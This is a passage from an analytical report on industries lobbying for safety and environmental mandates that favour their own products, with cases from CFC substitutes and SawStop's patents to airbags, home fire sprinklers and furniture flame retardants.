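The ozone hole and the threat of American law were probably the main reasons DuPont changed its position, and the prospect of selling substitutes made the change affordable.

### How far the producers shaped the rules

The companies had more influence over the treaty's terms than over its existence. Falkner argues this influence came from their control of technology. Governments never seriously considered running their own research programmes to find substitutes, so they relied on the companies to tell them which cuts were feasible and how soon.

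Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) contain chlorine but do much less damage to ozone than CFCs, and the 1987 treaty did not restrict them. DuPont expanded its production of HCFCs while it developed HFCs, and at one point it planned to meet up to 40 percent of future CFC demand with HCFCs. ICI moved more quickly to HFCs. Their governments came to differ in the same way. In the mid-1980s the United States had pressed reluctant European governments to cut CFCs, but by the early 1990s most European countries were campaigning for an early end to certain HCFCs and the United States was resisting.

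Producers also protected their patents. When governments revised the treaty in London in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, developing countries wanted access to the new technology. Richer countries created a fund to help them and promised easier access, but rejected compulsory licensing.

The producers never got a rule that required anyone to buy their substitutes. The treaty restricted the harmful chemicals but left the choice of replacement open, much as a performance standard does, and many customers chose something else. The electronics industry cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113, which both producers and users had thought especially hard to replace. In 1988 AT&T and a small company called Petroferm announced that a naturally derived product could clean the boards, and other manufacturers changed their processes so that the boards needed no cleaning. According to Falkner, world consumption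 of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. Maxwell and Briscoe describe CFC-113 as the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business.

In Europe, aerosol manufacturers switched to hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than HCFCs. In Germany, Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt refrigerator maker to build models that used hydrocarbons as the refrigerant. By 1996 hydrocarbon systems had 90 percent of the German household market. American companies stayed with HFC-134a, partly because US health and safety regulations effectively kept hydrocarbon refrigerators out. Those regulations favoured the chemical companies' product, but regulators had a reason to be cautious because hydrocarbons are flammable.

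Andersen and colleagues estimate that only 15 percent of the uses of ozone-depleting chemicals switched to fluorinated substitutes. Other technologies, better containment and doing without took care of the rest. That sounds like a defeat for the producers, but at five to ten times the old price, 15 percent of the old volume would bring in between 75 and 150 percent of the old revenue. (This is only a rough guide, because a share of uses isn't a share of tonnage, and actual prices may have differed from the forecasts.)

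### The next round: HFO-1234yf

DuPont tended to change its view of a chemical when it had a replacement to sell. In 1990, when Congress was considering limits on HCFCs, a company spokesman warned lawmakers to be sceptical of claims that other technologies were ready. In 2007, DuPont wanted governments to speed up the phase-out of HCFCs. *Statement of Mack McFarland, Ph.D* (2007) told a House committee that alternatives now existed for virtually all applications. This claim was much more believable after seventeen years of development, so the reversal isn't proof of bad faith.

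HFCs trap heat, so the European Union had decided to phase out HFC-134a in new car models from 2011. McFarland testified that DuPont had announced possible replacements in February 2006, and that the leading candidates had only about 3 percent of the warming effect of HFC-134a. He also proposed an American cap on HFCs, measured by their warming effect, with possible "special consideration" for low-warming alternatives, which DuPont was developing. The cap would have made competing HFCs scarcer and more expensive without naming DuPont's product.

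Most carmakers adopted HFO-1234yf as the replacement, a refrigerant that DuPont and Honeywell had developed together and held patents on. In 2014 the European Commission sent the two companies formal objections because it suspected that their cooperation had limited the refrigerant's supply and technical development. Such objections are accusations that a company can answer, and they do not establish that it broke the law.

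In the United States, chemical makers took sides in court according to their interests. In 2015 the EPA used its powers over ozone-depleting chemicals to restrict HFCs, and two HFC makers, Mexichem and Arkema, sued. Honeywell and Chemours, which DuPont had created from its fluorochemicals business, took the EPA's side. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could not force companies that had already switched to HFCs to switch again. Honeywell and Chemours asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, but it declined. Congress settled whether the EPA had the authority in December 2020, when it passed a law directing the agency to cut HFC production and consumption by 85 percent by 2036.

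This case fits the popular story about DuPont better than the CFC treaty does. The companies had a patented product before the United States introduced its restrictions, and they defended those restrictions in court against rivals who sold the older chemicals.

### Public gains and later harms

By 2017 the world had phased out 99 percent of the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty controls, according to Andersen and colleagues. They expected atmospheric chlorine and bromine to return to pre-1980 levels around the middle of the century, and the ozone layer to recover by the end of the century, if countries followed the rules. Less ultraviolet light means fewer skin cancers and cataracts and less damage to crops. The phase-out also slowed global warming, because CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases.

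The World Resources Institute's *Ozone Protection in the United States* found that many American industries eliminated CFCs faster, more cheaply or with greater environmental benefits than they had expected.

The substitutes did some harm. HCFCs still deplete ozone, and factories that make HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a gas with 11,700 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide. HFC-23 escapes unless the operator captures and destroys it. HFCs generally warm the climate less than the CFCs they replaced, but about as much as HCFCs or more. In 2016 governments amended the Montreal Protocol to phase down HFCs too. HFO-1234yf avoids most of the warming, but it breaks down into trifluoroacetic acid, which persists in water.

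Some of this harm was avoidable. Scientists warned as early as 1988 that HCFC-22 might prove unacceptable, and Falkner says governments and companies largely ignored them because they wanted a quick replacement. German household refrigerators worked without HFCs, but large commercial cooling systems were harder to convert. Waiting for a better refrigerant would also have meant releasing more CFCs.

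## What happens when one company holds the patents on the required technology?

DuPont and Honeywell held patents on the refrigerant that most carmakers chose, but no law required them to choose it. SawStop, an American maker of table saws, came closer to an outright mandate. In 2003 it asked the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to require a kind of safety device that it had invented and was patenting. The CPSC considered the request for 22 years and then dropped it.

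The oil company Unocal helped California write rules for cleaner gasoline without mentioning that it had applied for a patent on some of the fuels refiners would need to make. California adopted the rules, and Unocal later demanded royalties.

### A saw that detects skin

A table saw has a circular blade that sticks up through a flat table, and the user pushes wood into it. SawStop's system puts a small electrical signal on the blade, and a finger that touches the blade changes the signal. A brake then slams a block of aluminium into the teeth, which stops the blade and drops it below the table. SawStop demonstrates this with a hot dog, which is barely nicked.

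The brake usually ruins the blade, and a new brake cartridge costs about $95. Users also have to switch the system off to cut aluminium or very wet wood, because these conduct electricity too.

Stephen Gass, a physicist and patent attorney, invented the SawStop system in 1999 and tried to license it to the big toolmakers. According to Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices*, most of them thought it too expensive and feared liability if it failed. Their trade group, the Power Tool Institute, blames SawStop's terms. Its *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule* describes a demand for 8 percent of the retail price of every saw with the technology, along with other terms the group considered onerous. On a $400 saw, the royalty would be $32, less than the $58 that SawStop later gave as the added cost of the system, so the royalty alone probably wasn't what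 prevented a deal.

Gass and his colleagues then founded a company to make the saws themselves. When they petitioned the CPSC in April 2003, the company had patents, but the first saws with the brake were still about a year from reaching the market. Gass later gave more than $40,000 to the campaigns of California legislators in support of a state mandate, which also failed.

SawStop's petition asked for a performance standard, which suits a patent owner well enough if its patents cover every practical way of meeting it.

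### The proposed rule and its price

The CPSC formally began considering a rule in October 2011. In 2017 it voted three to two to propose one, *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws*, and in 2023 it revised the proposal under the same title. Under both versions, a saw could cut no deeper than 3.5 millimetres into an artificial finger that approached the blade at one metre per second. The limit came from research showing that cuts deeper than about 4 millimetres tend to need serious medical treatment. Neither version specified how the saw should detect the finger or protect it.

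In the 2023 notice, the CPSC estimated that table saw blades cause 49,176 injuries a year that need medical treatment. Amputations make up about 9 percent of these injuries but more than half of their cost. The toolmakers disputed nearly every figure.

| | CPSC | Power Tool Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of injuries per year | $3.97 billion | At most half the CPSC's figure |
| Price increase for a bench saw, the cheapest type | $285 to $700 | $900 to $1,000 |
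| Net benefit of the rule per year | $1.28 to $2.32 billion | A loss of $388 million |

The CPSC's estimate of the net benefit is somewhat too high on its own assumptions. The agency assumed that the technology would prevent 90 percent of the injury costs, but it counted all of them as prevented in its final calculation. Using the 90 percent figure gives a net benefit of about $1.1 to $2.1 billion. The calculation excludes royalties because they move money from one company to another. Miller and Yarborough report an estimate from the 2017 proposal that SawStop would receive $30 to $35 million a year in royalties, which is small compared with the claimed benefits.

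Pain and suffering, which the CPSC valued from jury awards, accounts for 69 percent of the injury costs. If it were left out, and the same share applied to bench saws, the rule would save roughly $980 over the life of a bench saw, compared with a cost that the CPSC estimated at $338 to $1,210. Much of the benefit therefore rests on these awards, though it would be strange to count a lost finger as only a medical bill and some missed work.

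A bigger disagreement is about blade guards. Since 2010, a voluntary industry standard has called for an improved, removable guard on new saws. A CPSC study of injuries in 2017 found that the risk was about seven times higher on saws that didn't meet this standard. The toolmakers concluded that injuries would fall anyway as people replaced their old saws.

The CPSC answered that injuries hadn't fallen. Hospital emergency departments treated an estimated 30,100 people in 2010 and 30,000 in 2021, although saws with the new guards had become the majority. If half the saws in use had a guard that removed six-sevenths of the risk, injuries should have dropped by about 43 percent. A likely explanation is that people take the guards off, as they had in 22 of the 25 cases involving the new type that the CPSC examined. People who bought newer saws may also have been more careful to begin with.

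If the toolmakers were right about the guards, however, there would be little case for the rule. The CPSC conceded that the net benefits then "would not be strongly negative and could be positive".

The rule would also have priced some people out. The CPSC expected the cheapest saws to more than double in price, to $400 or more, and total sales to fall by between 17 and 50 percent. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2024), which represents small businesses within the federal government, warned that most, if not all, small manufacturers would leave the market. But SawStop also had public-interest support with a reasonable case behind it, including from Consumer Reports (2024), which urged the CPSC to finish the rule as soon as it could.

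### Could anyone else comply?

Bosch had already built a saw that met the proposed standard. Its REAXX saw, introduced in 2015, fired an explosive charge to push the blade below the table without damaging the blade. In CPSC tests it cut 1.8 to 2.5 millimetres into an artificial finger, compared with 1.5 to 2.8 millimetres for SawStop's saw.

SawStop took Bosch to the US International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe American patents. In January 2017, the commission found that Bosch had infringed two SawStop patents (the Power Tool Institute counts six) and barred Bosch's REAXX saw from the country. Four months later, the CPSC proposed its rule. A saw could meet the proposed safety standard and still be illegal to import, which is why the toolmakers said the CPSC would in effect be imposing a design standard.

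The CPSC replied that patents expire and that a mandate would encourage new inventions. Two SawStop patents had expired by 2023. The agency also pointed to a system from the Austrian company Felder that senses a hand before it touches the blade and uses electromagnets to pull the blade away. But Felder sold this only as an option on its most expensive saws, at more than $25,000, so it was little evidence of what was feasible on a $400 saw.

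The CPSC proposed giving rivals 36 months to develop technology or negotiate licenses before the rule took effect. The law normally allows no more than 180 days.

Two commissioners drew opposite conclusions from this uncertainty, in statements attached to CPSC's *Minutes of Commission Meeting* (2023). Peter Feldman, who cast the only vote against the 2023 proposal, complained that the agency didn't know the status of most of SawStop's more than 100 patents or whether SawStop would license them. He thought the agency was risking a monopoly because it had "shrugged its shoulders at the possibility".

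Richard Trumka called the licensing problem a "red herring". Several big toolmakers, including Bosch and Stanley Black and Decker, had developed their own system through a joint venture, and he suspected they were keeping it off the market to avoid lawsuits over their other saws. If a company sells one saw that protects fingers, people injured by its cheaper saws can argue that the company knew how to prevent the injury. The Power Tool Institute confirms that the joint venture has a system and claims that it reacts faster than SawStop's, but says that selling it would bring a patent suit costing each side at least $7 million to $10 million. Both explanations could be true, and the fear of a patent suit was reasonable after what happened to Bosch.

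### A pledge that starts too late

In February 2024 SawStop promised to dedicate US patent 9,724,840 to the public on the day a rule requiring such technology on all table saws took effect. Anyone could then use the invention for free. SawStop's chief executive, Matt Howard, said opponents had identified this patent as their main obstacle and that the company would not let it stand in the way of safer saws.

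The timing of the patent release could have left rivals with a gap in production. If the CPSC had published a final rule on 1 January 2025, the rule would have taken effect on 1 January 2028, and SawStop would have released the patent the same day. Manufacturers told the CPSC that redesigning a saw and retooling the factory takes one to three years. A rival that waited for the patent would therefore have had no new saw to sell until some time between 2029 and 2031, and it could no longer have made its old ones. It could have sold leftover stock, but the proposed rule limited how much a company could build up beforehand.

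A rival couldn't safely use the three years before 2028 to prepare either. American patent law forbids making, using or selling a patented invention without permission, and the exception for experiments is too narrow to cover product development, so even a prototype could infringe. The CPSC had proposed the 36-month delay to give competitors time to prepare, but under its pledge SawStop withheld the patent for the same 36 months. Trumka wanted a much shorter delay, perhaps 30 days, which would have released the patent sooner but left rivals even less time to prepare.

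The objection is weaker for some companies than for others. American patents don't cover work done abroad, and nearly all imported table saws come from Taiwan and China. A company might therefore have developed its saw there, unless SawStop also held patents in those countries. The members of the joint venture also had a head start. Small manufacturers had neither advantage, and the CPSC expected most of them to depend on a license from a competitor.

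SawStop had a fair reason to make the pledge conditional. If it had given up the patent in 2024, it would have lost a valuable asset, and the rule never came. But it could have immediately promised not to sue over prototypes and factory preparations, while keeping its right to sue over sales until the rule took effect. It would then have lost very little if the rule failed.

Representatives Marie Gluesenkamp Perez and Jeff Duncan proposed a different solution in Congress. Their bill, described in a press release distributed by Public (2024), would have barred any such rule until at least five years after SawStop dedicated the relevant patents or they expired, which would have given rivals plenty of time. But SawStop had pledged to release the patent only when a rule took effect, so the bill would have created a deadlock by requiring the release to come five years before the rule.

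SawStop would have stood to gain from a mandate even if it had timed its pledge better. All its saws already had the brake, and the cheapest cost about $900. A mandate would have raised the price of the $150 saws that undercut it, whoever owned the patents. The firm that already fitted the device in the earlier two-firm example benefited in much the same way.

### The "gatekeeper" objection

SawStop had pledged only one patent. At a CPSC hearing in February 2024, commissioners asked Howard about licensing the others on fair terms. He said he didn't know of any that would stop competitors from developing this type of technology, and told them, "We are not a gatekeeper." When they pressed him for a commitment, he said the topic was moot.

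In May SawStop sued Felder for infringing three of the other patents. In response, *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* (2024) called SawStop "very much a gatekeeper" and said the rule would cost consumers far more than the CPSC had believed.

Filing a suit doesn't prove that Felder infringed any patents, and a company may defend its patents while sincerely wanting safer saws. SawStop could also say, with some justification, that after it gave up the patent its critics complained about most, they objected to others. One patent the Power Tool Institute cited, on using the blade's momentum to pull it below the table, expires in 2026, before the rule could have taken effect.

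Still, the suit badly damaged the CPSC's argument. The agency had cited Felder's system as evidence that companies could meet the standard without SawStop, and SawStop was now suing Felder for infringing its patents. The suit also made Howard's answer at the hearing hard to accept. He may not have known in February which patents would block a competitor, but by May his company had found three that it thought Felder was infringing.

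The Power Tool Institute says that in 2014 UL, which writes voluntary safety standards, asked SawStop which of its patents a proposed standard would require. SawStop declined to say and reserved all its rights. UL's voting members rejected similar standards in 2015 and 2016.

### Why the CPSC dropped the rule

The CPSC announced on 20 August 2025 that it was abandoning the table saw rule (*Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly, Unsupported, and Anti-Competitive Rulemakings*, 2025). Its formal notice, published on 29 September (Federal Register, 2025), said only that the agency no longer intended to issue a final rule, and didn't mention patents.

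The agency's leaders did mention the patents elsewhere. In *Remarks of Acting Chairman Peter A Feldman*, Feldman said the proposal had risked "a government-sanctioned monopoly". CPSC (2026) later took credit for preventing one and claimed that the rule would have mandated "a single patented" technology. That claim is inaccurate because the proposal left the method open, though SawStop's lawsuits had made the mistake easier to defend. The same statement also criticized the rule's cost to small businesses and hobbyists.

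Feldman had already raised his 2025 concern about monopoly when he voted against the proposal in 2023. The patents hadn't changed much by 2025, but the CPSC's membership had. Morrison Foerster's *CPSC Declares a Regulatory "Turning Point"* recounts that President Trump removed the three Democratic commissioners in May 2025 and that the Supreme Court let the removals stand while the case continued. Those three had cast all the votes for the 2023 proposal, knowing about the patents.

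The CPSC also dropped five other rulemakings on the same day, including rules on off-highway vehicles and aerosol dusters, where no company like SawStop was involved. If patents had been the only problem, the agency could have postponed the rule until they expired, as the bill in Congress proposed. The change of administration is therefore the best explanation for the withdrawal. Cost and SawStop's patents gave the new leadership good arguments for a decision it would probably have made anyway. The Federal Trade Commission had also recommended rolling the proposal back, which the National Consumers League angrily criticized in *NCL Blasts FTC for Undermining Table Saw Safety Standards*.

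The patents may have mattered more before 2025. They gave the toolmakers an objection that supporters of the technology could share. Duncan, for example, called the technology "a great safety implementation" but opposed a mandate while SawStop held the patent.

### Unocal's hidden patent

Unocal's case, which involved air pollution rather than product safety, shows what can happen when a regulator doesn't know about a patent. Around 1990 the California Air Resources Board was writing gasoline standards to reduce smog. Unocal's researchers had been testing how a fuel's properties affect a car's emissions. One important property was the temperature at which half the fuel has evaporated. Unocal applied for a patent on certain low-emission fuels in December 1990, and in 1991 it gave the board its research results.

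According to a 2003 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) complaint, Unocal told the board in August 1991 that its data were "nonproprietary" and available to anyone who asked, but didn't mention the patent application. The board adopted its standards that November, including a limit on the evaporation temperature, and much of the gasoline that met them turned out to fall within Unocal's patent claims.

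The patent office granted the first patent in 1994, and Unocal announced it in January 1995. By then refiners had spent heavily on converting their plants, and the rules were about a year from taking effect. In 1991 the board could have considered different limits, or asked Unocal for a license as a condition of using its research. By 1995 changing the limits would have wasted much of the refiners' investment, so Unocal could charge them for avoiding the cost of switching as well as for the value of its invention.

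The major refiners challenged the patent in court, but in 1997 a jury awarded Unocal 5.75 cents for each infringing gallon, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2000. Unocal had meanwhile sold its California refineries, so it could collect royalties under the rules without having to comply with them.

The FTC accused Unocal of gaining monopoly power by deceiving the board, and estimated that the patents could cost consumers more than $500 million a year. An administrative judge dismissed most of the case because antitrust law generally protects companies that petition the government. The FTC's commissioners reinstated it in 2004, ruling that this protection doesn't always cover deliberate misrepresentation. In 2005 Chevron, one of the refiners that had fought the patent, bought Unocal. To settle the FTC's objections, the two companies agreed to stop enforcing the gasoline patents and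 release them to the public.

Because the case settled, there was no final ruling on whether Unocal had deceived the board. A company can give away its data and still own a patent on the fuel. But a regulator who heard the word "nonproprietary" would hardly have expected a royalty claim four years later.

### Disclosure and timing

Unocal's silence worked for a while. The board adopted its standards without a fight over patents, whereas SawStop's patents were widely known, so opponents could attack them throughout the rulemaking. But this difference isn't enough to explain why one rule was adopted and the other wasn't. California wanted cleaner gasoline regardless of what Unocal did, and other companies also supplied it with research. SawStop was asking a divided federal agency to double the price of a cheap tool, over the objections of most of the companies that made it.

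The CPSC had more options than the California board because it knew about the patents. It could propose a longer delay, look for rival technologies and question SawStop's chief executive in public. The board had no reason to do any of this in 1991, and the public got free use of Unocal's patents only because Chevron wanted to buy the company fourteen years later.

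## Have parts suppliers won mandates for their own equipment?

SawStop wanted a law that would bind its competitors. A parts supplier wants one that binds its customers. If every carmaker has to fit airbags, an airbag maker can sell to all of them, and it doesn't much matter which carmaker does well. (AI auditing firms would be in a similar position if a law required audits.)

A supplier that lobbies for a mandate is usually arguing against the companies it hopes to sell to, and it has to share the gain with other suppliers. Suppose a mandate would bring five equal suppliers a combined $50 million in profit, and the campaign for it costs $15 million. Each supplier would gain only $10 million, so none would pay for the campaign alone, even though together they would gain $35 million after paying for it. A trade association can divide the cost among its members, and it spares individual suppliers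 from opposing their customers in public.

### Catalytic converters

A catalytic converter cleans a car's exhaust by passing it over a catalyst. Distillations' *Clean Machine* (2015) dates the technology to the 1950s. The only likely customers were a handful of carmakers, and drivers had little reason to pay for cleaner air that everyone would share. The Pop History Dig describes a Justice Department lawsuit alleging that the big four carmakers conspired from 1953 to 1969 to delay pollution controls. If the allegation was true, better marketing would have done little to help suppliers sell converters to them.

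In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut the main exhaust pollutants by 90 percent by 1975 or 1976, as Senator Thomas Eagleton recalled at a later U.S. Senate hearing. The law set limits on emissions but let carmakers choose how to meet them. Carmakers objected strongly. The Cry Wolf Project quotes a General Motors (GM) vice-president who warned Congress that putting catalysts on all 1975 models could conceivably stop all the company's production.

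Catalyst suppliers gave regulators information that the carmakers might have preferred to leave out. One proposal was to require catalysts only in California. Universal Oil Products, which was going to supply Chrysler and GM, told the EPA that each unit would then cost three or four times as much, because the company would be using only a tenth of its production capacity. This information was useful, but it also served the company's interest in a wider requirement, which would use more of that capacity.

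Carmakers won two delays. But GM's production did not stop, and according to an article reprinted in the Congressional Record in 1975, the catalysts on that year's models had already achieved 83 percent of the final goal.

There is little evidence that suppliers campaigned for the 1970 law. Mooney (2007), in *The 3-Way Catalytic Converter*, credits emission rules with providing "the basis for the invention" of the improved catalyst he helped develop, which also removes nitrogen oxides. Most of the industry was created by the mandate, so its lobbying can't explain why the law passed.

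### Airbags

Airbag suppliers took part in the fight over requiring their product. From about 1970 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tried to require "passive restraints", which protect people who don't fasten a seat belt. *The Ability of Automakers to Introduce a Costly, Regulated New Technology* (Abeles 2004) describes how carmakers resisted for two decades. The government withdrew one version of the rule, and the Supreme Court found the withdrawal arbitrary in 1983. A new rule in 1984 let carmakers choose between airbags and cheaper automatic belts. In 1991 Congress required airbags specifically, in all new cars by the 1998 model year and in light trucks a year later.

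The suppliers mainly contributed evidence about cost. In 1979 they gave Congress a forecast of how airbag prices would fall as production grew, and their trade group, the Automotive Occupant Protection Association, produced more estimates in 1982. The association also sent a statement to the hearings published as the Senate Finance Committee's *Tax Credits for Installation of Airbags in Automobiles* (1982). The bill under discussion would have given carmakers $300 for each car with an airbag and taxed them $300 for each car without one. Insurers, who also had money at stake because they paid for injuries, were more prominent at those hearings than suppliers and made up three of the seven public witnesses.

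We can check the 1982 forecasts against later studies in which engineers took airbag systems apart and priced the parts. The table gives Abeles's figures for the cost to the car buyer, in 2002 dollars.

| Estimate | Production volume | Cost per car |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' association, 1982 | 500,000 | $498 |
| Suppliers' association, 1982 | 2,000,000 | $329 |
| GM, 1982 | 400,000 | $1,036 |
| GM, 1982 | Nearly all cars | $344 |
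| Ford, 1982 | 200,000 | $1,476 |
| Ford, 1982 | Nearly all cars | $419 |
| Measured, 1992 Ford Crown Victoria | 300,000 | $417 |
| Measured, 2000 Ford Taurus | 250,000 | $389 |

The suppliers don't seem to have understated the cost, though they had a reason to. Their forecast for 500,000 cars was higher than the measured cost at 300,000. The measured figures cover both front seats, whereas the forecasts often don't specify one airbag or two. If the suppliers meant only the driver's airbag, they overestimated by even more, because the driver's side of the Taurus system cost about $180. The comparison somewhat favors the suppliers, since airbag technology improved a lot after 1982.

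More surprisingly, the carmakers' forecasts were also quite good if nearly every car had an airbag. The alarming numbers came mostly from assuming that few cars would. (GM also used an unusually high markup. An internal government memo from 1979 put GM's own cost at $221 and the price to the buyer at $581. NHTSA's usual markup would have made the price about $442.)

Carmakers could defend the low volumes because the proposed standard didn't require airbags. If they could fit automatic belts instead, they would fit few airbags, so each airbag would be expensive, which was a reason to fit belts. Abeles concludes that regulators should have insisted on airbags from the start. This is a good argument for a design standard, though it was easier to make after drivers had rejected the automatic belts. It also suggests that a regulator should ask both sides what a device would cost at the volume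 the rule would create. The International Transport Forum calls the assumption that unit costs stay constant "almost per definition wrong".

The benefits were harder to predict. NHTSA, not the suppliers, made the official forecasts, and Abeles finds that it overestimated the lives saved and injuries prevented. In *Validating Benefit and Cost Estimates*, Thompson, Segui-Gomez and Graham (2002) compared the assumptions made in 1984 with real crashes and measured costs. They found airbags less cost-effective than those assumptions implied, but still considered them a reasonable investment in safety.

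Airbags also killed children, and occasionally adult drivers, in fairly slow crashes, so NHTSA proposed letting carmakers use weaker ones in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection*. Evans (2003), in *Airbag benefits, airbag costs*, put the total cost of airbags to car owners at $54 billion and considered their effect on injuries uncertain. NHTSA estimated that airbags had saved 12,776 lives by August 2003. If both figures are right, each life saved had cost about $4.2 million by then. That overstates the final cost per life, because the airbags already on the road went on saving lives, and it leaves out any effect on injuries.

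Other mandated devices have done worse. *Don't Tread on Anyone* applies Yandle's theory to the American requirement for tyre-pressure monitors. It associates the monitors with 11 fewer deaths a year from tyre failure, and estimates their net cost to society at between $752 million and $1.9 billion a year. A supplier's claims about benefits deserve more suspicion than its claims about cost, because engineers can price a device by taking it apart, but nobody can count the deaths it prevents until it has been in use for years.

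Airbag suppliers got a large market but had to compete hard for it. About 220,000 of the 1988-model cars sold in the United States had an airbag, and ten years later every new car had two. An employee of the supplier Takata told Abeles that the cost of a standard airbag module had fallen from over $200 to less than $50 in fifteen years. Autoliv, the largest supplier, warned investors that prices would keep falling because of carmakers' bargaining power.

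A more demanding rule could help some suppliers escape this competition. In 1998 a trade group for makers of airbags, belts and seats welcomed NHTSA's plan to require advanced airbags (The Auto Channel, 1998). The plan had a strong safety case after the deaths of the 1990s. But WardsAuto observed that the resulting rule favoured suppliers able to design a whole restraint system, and the trade group counted only five of those among its nearly 40 members.

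The suppliers probably had little effect on whether airbags became compulsory. By 1990, the year before Congress specifically required airbags, Chrysler and Ford were already racing to install them, and about half of the 1992 models sold in the United States had one. The 1984 rule had pushed carmakers toward airbags, and car buyers had started to care more about safety. The suppliers' evidence mattered more in earlier years, when carmakers were telling Congress that airbags would cost over $1,000.

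### Fire sprinklers in new homes

Sprinkler companies campaigned much more openly. Most American building codes follow model codes written by the International Code Council (ICC), a private organisation in which government officials cast the final votes. States and cities can adopt the model codes, change them or ignore them.

In May 2007 a proposal to require sprinklers in all new one- and two-family homes won 56 percent of the International Code Council vote but needed two-thirds. The National Fire Sprinkler Association, the industry's trade group, had been proposing code changes for more than 20 years. It announced in *International Code Council Sees Growing Support for Fire Sprinklers* (2007) that it would spend the next 18 months building a coalition.

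Only members who attend an ICC hearing can vote. According to JLC's *IRC Adopts Residential-Sprinkler Requirement*, the National Association of Home Builders had paid for enough opponents of the sprinkler requirement to travel to the 2007 meeting to swing the result. In September 2008 the IRC Fire Sprinkler Coalition, an alliance of more than 100 organisations that supported the requirement, paid for an estimated 900 people to attend, most of them fire officials. The proposal passed by 1,282 votes to 470, as reported in Occupational Health & Safety's *Residential Fire Sprinklers Proposal Approved at ICC Hearing* (2008).

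The payments may well have decided the vote. With 470 votes against, the proposal needed 940 in favour for a two-thirds majority, and it got 342 more than that. If the 900 people all voted yes, and more than 342 of them would have stayed at home without the money, the proposal would have failed without the payments. The coalition's director, Jeff Shapiro, told the Center for Public Integrity that he didn't know how many people it had paid for, but that they had signed a contract confirming that nobody was asking them to vote a particular way. That contract is a weak safeguard if the coalition already knew how they would vote.

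It's less clear how much of the money came from sprinkler companies. In a letter to the ICC, the Washington Association of Building Officials (2008) alleged that the sprinkler industry and the plumbers' union had supplied a large part of it. The association cited an estimate that the rule could create a market worth $3 billion a year, and said the builders had paid for voters too. The builders appealed, but the ICC's appeals board unanimously found no significant irregularity. By 2010 the ICC had policies on who could pay for travel to its hearings, according to the International Code Council's *ICC Board Denies IECC Voter Eligibility Challenges* (2011). Packing a private standards body's vote can also break antitrust law, the issue in a case about electrical conduit.

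The firefighters had their own reasons to vote yes. Four months before the vote, a house fire in Virginia injured seven firefighters, one of whom was severely burned, and the local fire marshal thought sprinklers would have prevented the injuries. The firefighters were the "Baptists" in this coalition, the members who wanted the mandate for safety reasons. The sprinkler companies needed them because firefighters who worked for local governments could vote.

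As with airbags, the supporters' estimates were closer to the actual costs. For a house of about 2,200 square feet, they relied on a federal estimate of $2,200 to $3,300, while the builders said $5,573 before financing and other costs. A study reported by JLC found an average of $1.61 per square foot in ten communities that already required sprinklers, or about $3,540 for the same house. A 2013 follow-up, cited by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, found an average of $1.35 per square foot covered, or at most $2,970 for that house.

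Both studies came from the research foundation of the National Fire Protection Association, which receives funding from sprinkler makers, so they aren't independent. Still, they measured costs in places where installers already had regular work, as installers would under a mandate. Estimates have since moved further apart. Builders in Maine now put the cost at $15,000 to $20,000 for a $400,000 house, according to *This safety feature is driving up Maine home costs* (Bangor Daily News, 2025).

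Supporters often say that sprinklers reduce the risk of dying in a house fire by about 80 percent. Maine's fire marshal gave lawmakers a figure of 82 percent, but he was comparing homes that had both sprinklers and smoke alarms with homes that had neither. New homes already have to have smoke alarms, so some of that reduction wouldn't come from the sprinkler mandate. The builders replied that 99.5 percent of people in homes with working alarms survive a fire, which is also a little misleading, since most house fires wouldn't kill anyone anyway.

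ProPublica's *Fire Fight* found no independent national study that settled the question. The best local evidence comes from places with early mandates. Prince George's County in Maryland, which has required sprinklers since 1992, had recorded no fire deaths in homes with them, compared with at least 55 in one- and two-family homes without them. But the homes with sprinklers were also newer, and the county doesn't say how many homes of each kind there are. Sprinklers almost certainly save some lives, but it's much less certain how many they save in new houses with working alarms.

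The 2008 victory brought the sprinkler companies less than they had hoped for. Builders fought the requirement in state governments, where they had more allies. In Virginia, real estate and construction interests had given state politicians $68 million since 1996, compared with less than $2 million from firefighters. South Carolina's building council adopted the sprinkler requirement in 2010, and the state House voted 89 to 19 to block it. When the state fire marshal persuaded the council to adopt it again in 2012, he lost his job, and the council reversed its decision.

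ProPublica counted at least 25 states where industry groups helped stop a mandate for sprinklers in new houses. Only California, Maryland and the District of Columbia adopted the requirement, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Fire sprinklers in new houses*. Most of the roughly four million houses and duplexes built in the years after the vote have no sprinklers.

The National Fire Sprinkler Association nevertheless counts its work on residential codes as a success. In *Shaping Codes and Standards*, it tells members that this work opened "an entirely new market of tens of thousands of systems annually" and describes such results as a return on investment. That market is valuable, but small compared with the one that a rule covering every new American home would have created.

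## When have safety rules been used to exclude rivals or sell products that did not help?

Airbags and sprinklers save lives, regardless of how much their makers earn from them. Flame retardants in furniture are a much worse case, because the amount used in an ordinary sofa gave people little or no protection from fire.

In 1975 California adopted Technical Bulletin 117 (TB 117), which required the foam inside furniture to withstand a candle-like flame for 12 seconds. Manufacturers passed the test by adding flame retardants, up to two pounds in a large couch, and many followed the California rule for furniture they sold nationwide. TB 117 was a performance standard that didn't name a chemical, but it gave chemical makers a national market.

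### Who campaigned for flame retardants

Cigarettes were causing many fires, and since the 1920s lawmakers had tried and failed to require cigarettes that were less likely to start them. California regulated furniture instead. Callahan, Roe and Hawthorne (2012), reporting for the Chicago Tribune, found from internal industry documents that cigarette companies wanted the rest of the country to do the same.

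Peter Sparber, a former vice-president of the cigarette makers' trade group, helped organise the National Association of State Fire Marshals in 1989 and volunteered as its legislative consultant. With his help, the marshals petitioned in 1992 for federal rules requiring flame-retardant furniture. The trade group was paying him $200 an hour for work that included the petition. Tom Brace, a founder of the association, said he hadn't known about the payments in the early days but insisted the marshals had debated the issues and made their own decisions.

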